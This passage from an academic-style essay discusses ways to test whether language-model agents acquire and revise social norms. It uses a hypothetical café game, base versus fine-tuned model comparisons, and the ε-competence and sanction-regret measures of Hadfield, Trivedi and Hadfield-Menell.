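To find out which stakes language models acquire in training, Anagnou and Salge propose comparing a model's base version, which has only learned to predict text, with its fine-tuned version. In one study they discuss, instruction tuning sharply reduced conformity in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, whose base versions conformed little to begin with. If only the fine-tuned version revised its norm in the café, fine-tuning would be the likely source of the ability. But base models are worse at following instructions, so researchers would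 first have to check that the base version could play the game. The comparison also requires developers to release both versions.

A second comparison would state the payoffs in one condition and leave them out in the other. Customers in the first might see a table of points, while those in the second learn only that draughts make the café unpleasant. If groups revised their norm without the table, they would have to be acting on some concern about the cold or one another that the researchers had not spelled out. Even then, a model might recognise a familiar problem. Anagnou and Salge raise this doubt about an experiment based on the El Farol Bar, a puzzle about when to visit a crowded bar. Shortening the name to "Bar" did not change the agents' behaviour, but the models could still have recognised the puzzle's structure.

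They also suggest using logs from deployed systems to reconstruct a past situation, then replaying it with the agents unable to sanction one another. The tests would use real situations instead of invented cafés. This would work best when all the participants are artificial, because people in the original log cannot respond if the replay goes differently.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell define normative competence mathematically. An agent is competent to within ε if, across a range of communities, its expected reward is within ε of what an agent that already knew each community's norms would get. They point out that ε cannot be arbitrarily small if the only way to learn a rule is to break it. In the café, an agent that needed one cross to discover each new rule would lose 20 points every time the norm changed.

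This definition suits a newcomer better than a group that is changing its own norm. The agent starts out unsure which norms are in force and updates its beliefs as it receives feedback. To represent revision, the definition would have to allow the norms themselves to change over time, partly because of what the agents do.

The same difficulty affects another of their measures, sanction regret. It counts how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would under the community's established policy, with later acts counting for less. A customer who abandons the left door ten rounds before everyone else violates the old norm ten times, although the group needs someone to move first. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell partly recognise the problem, because they want agents that can distinguish deliberate challenges to a norm from accidental misbehaviour. In the café, researchers could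 calculate each customer's sanction regret under both the old and the new norm. Early movers would have high regret under the old norm and low regret under the new one, while customers who never changed would show the opposite.
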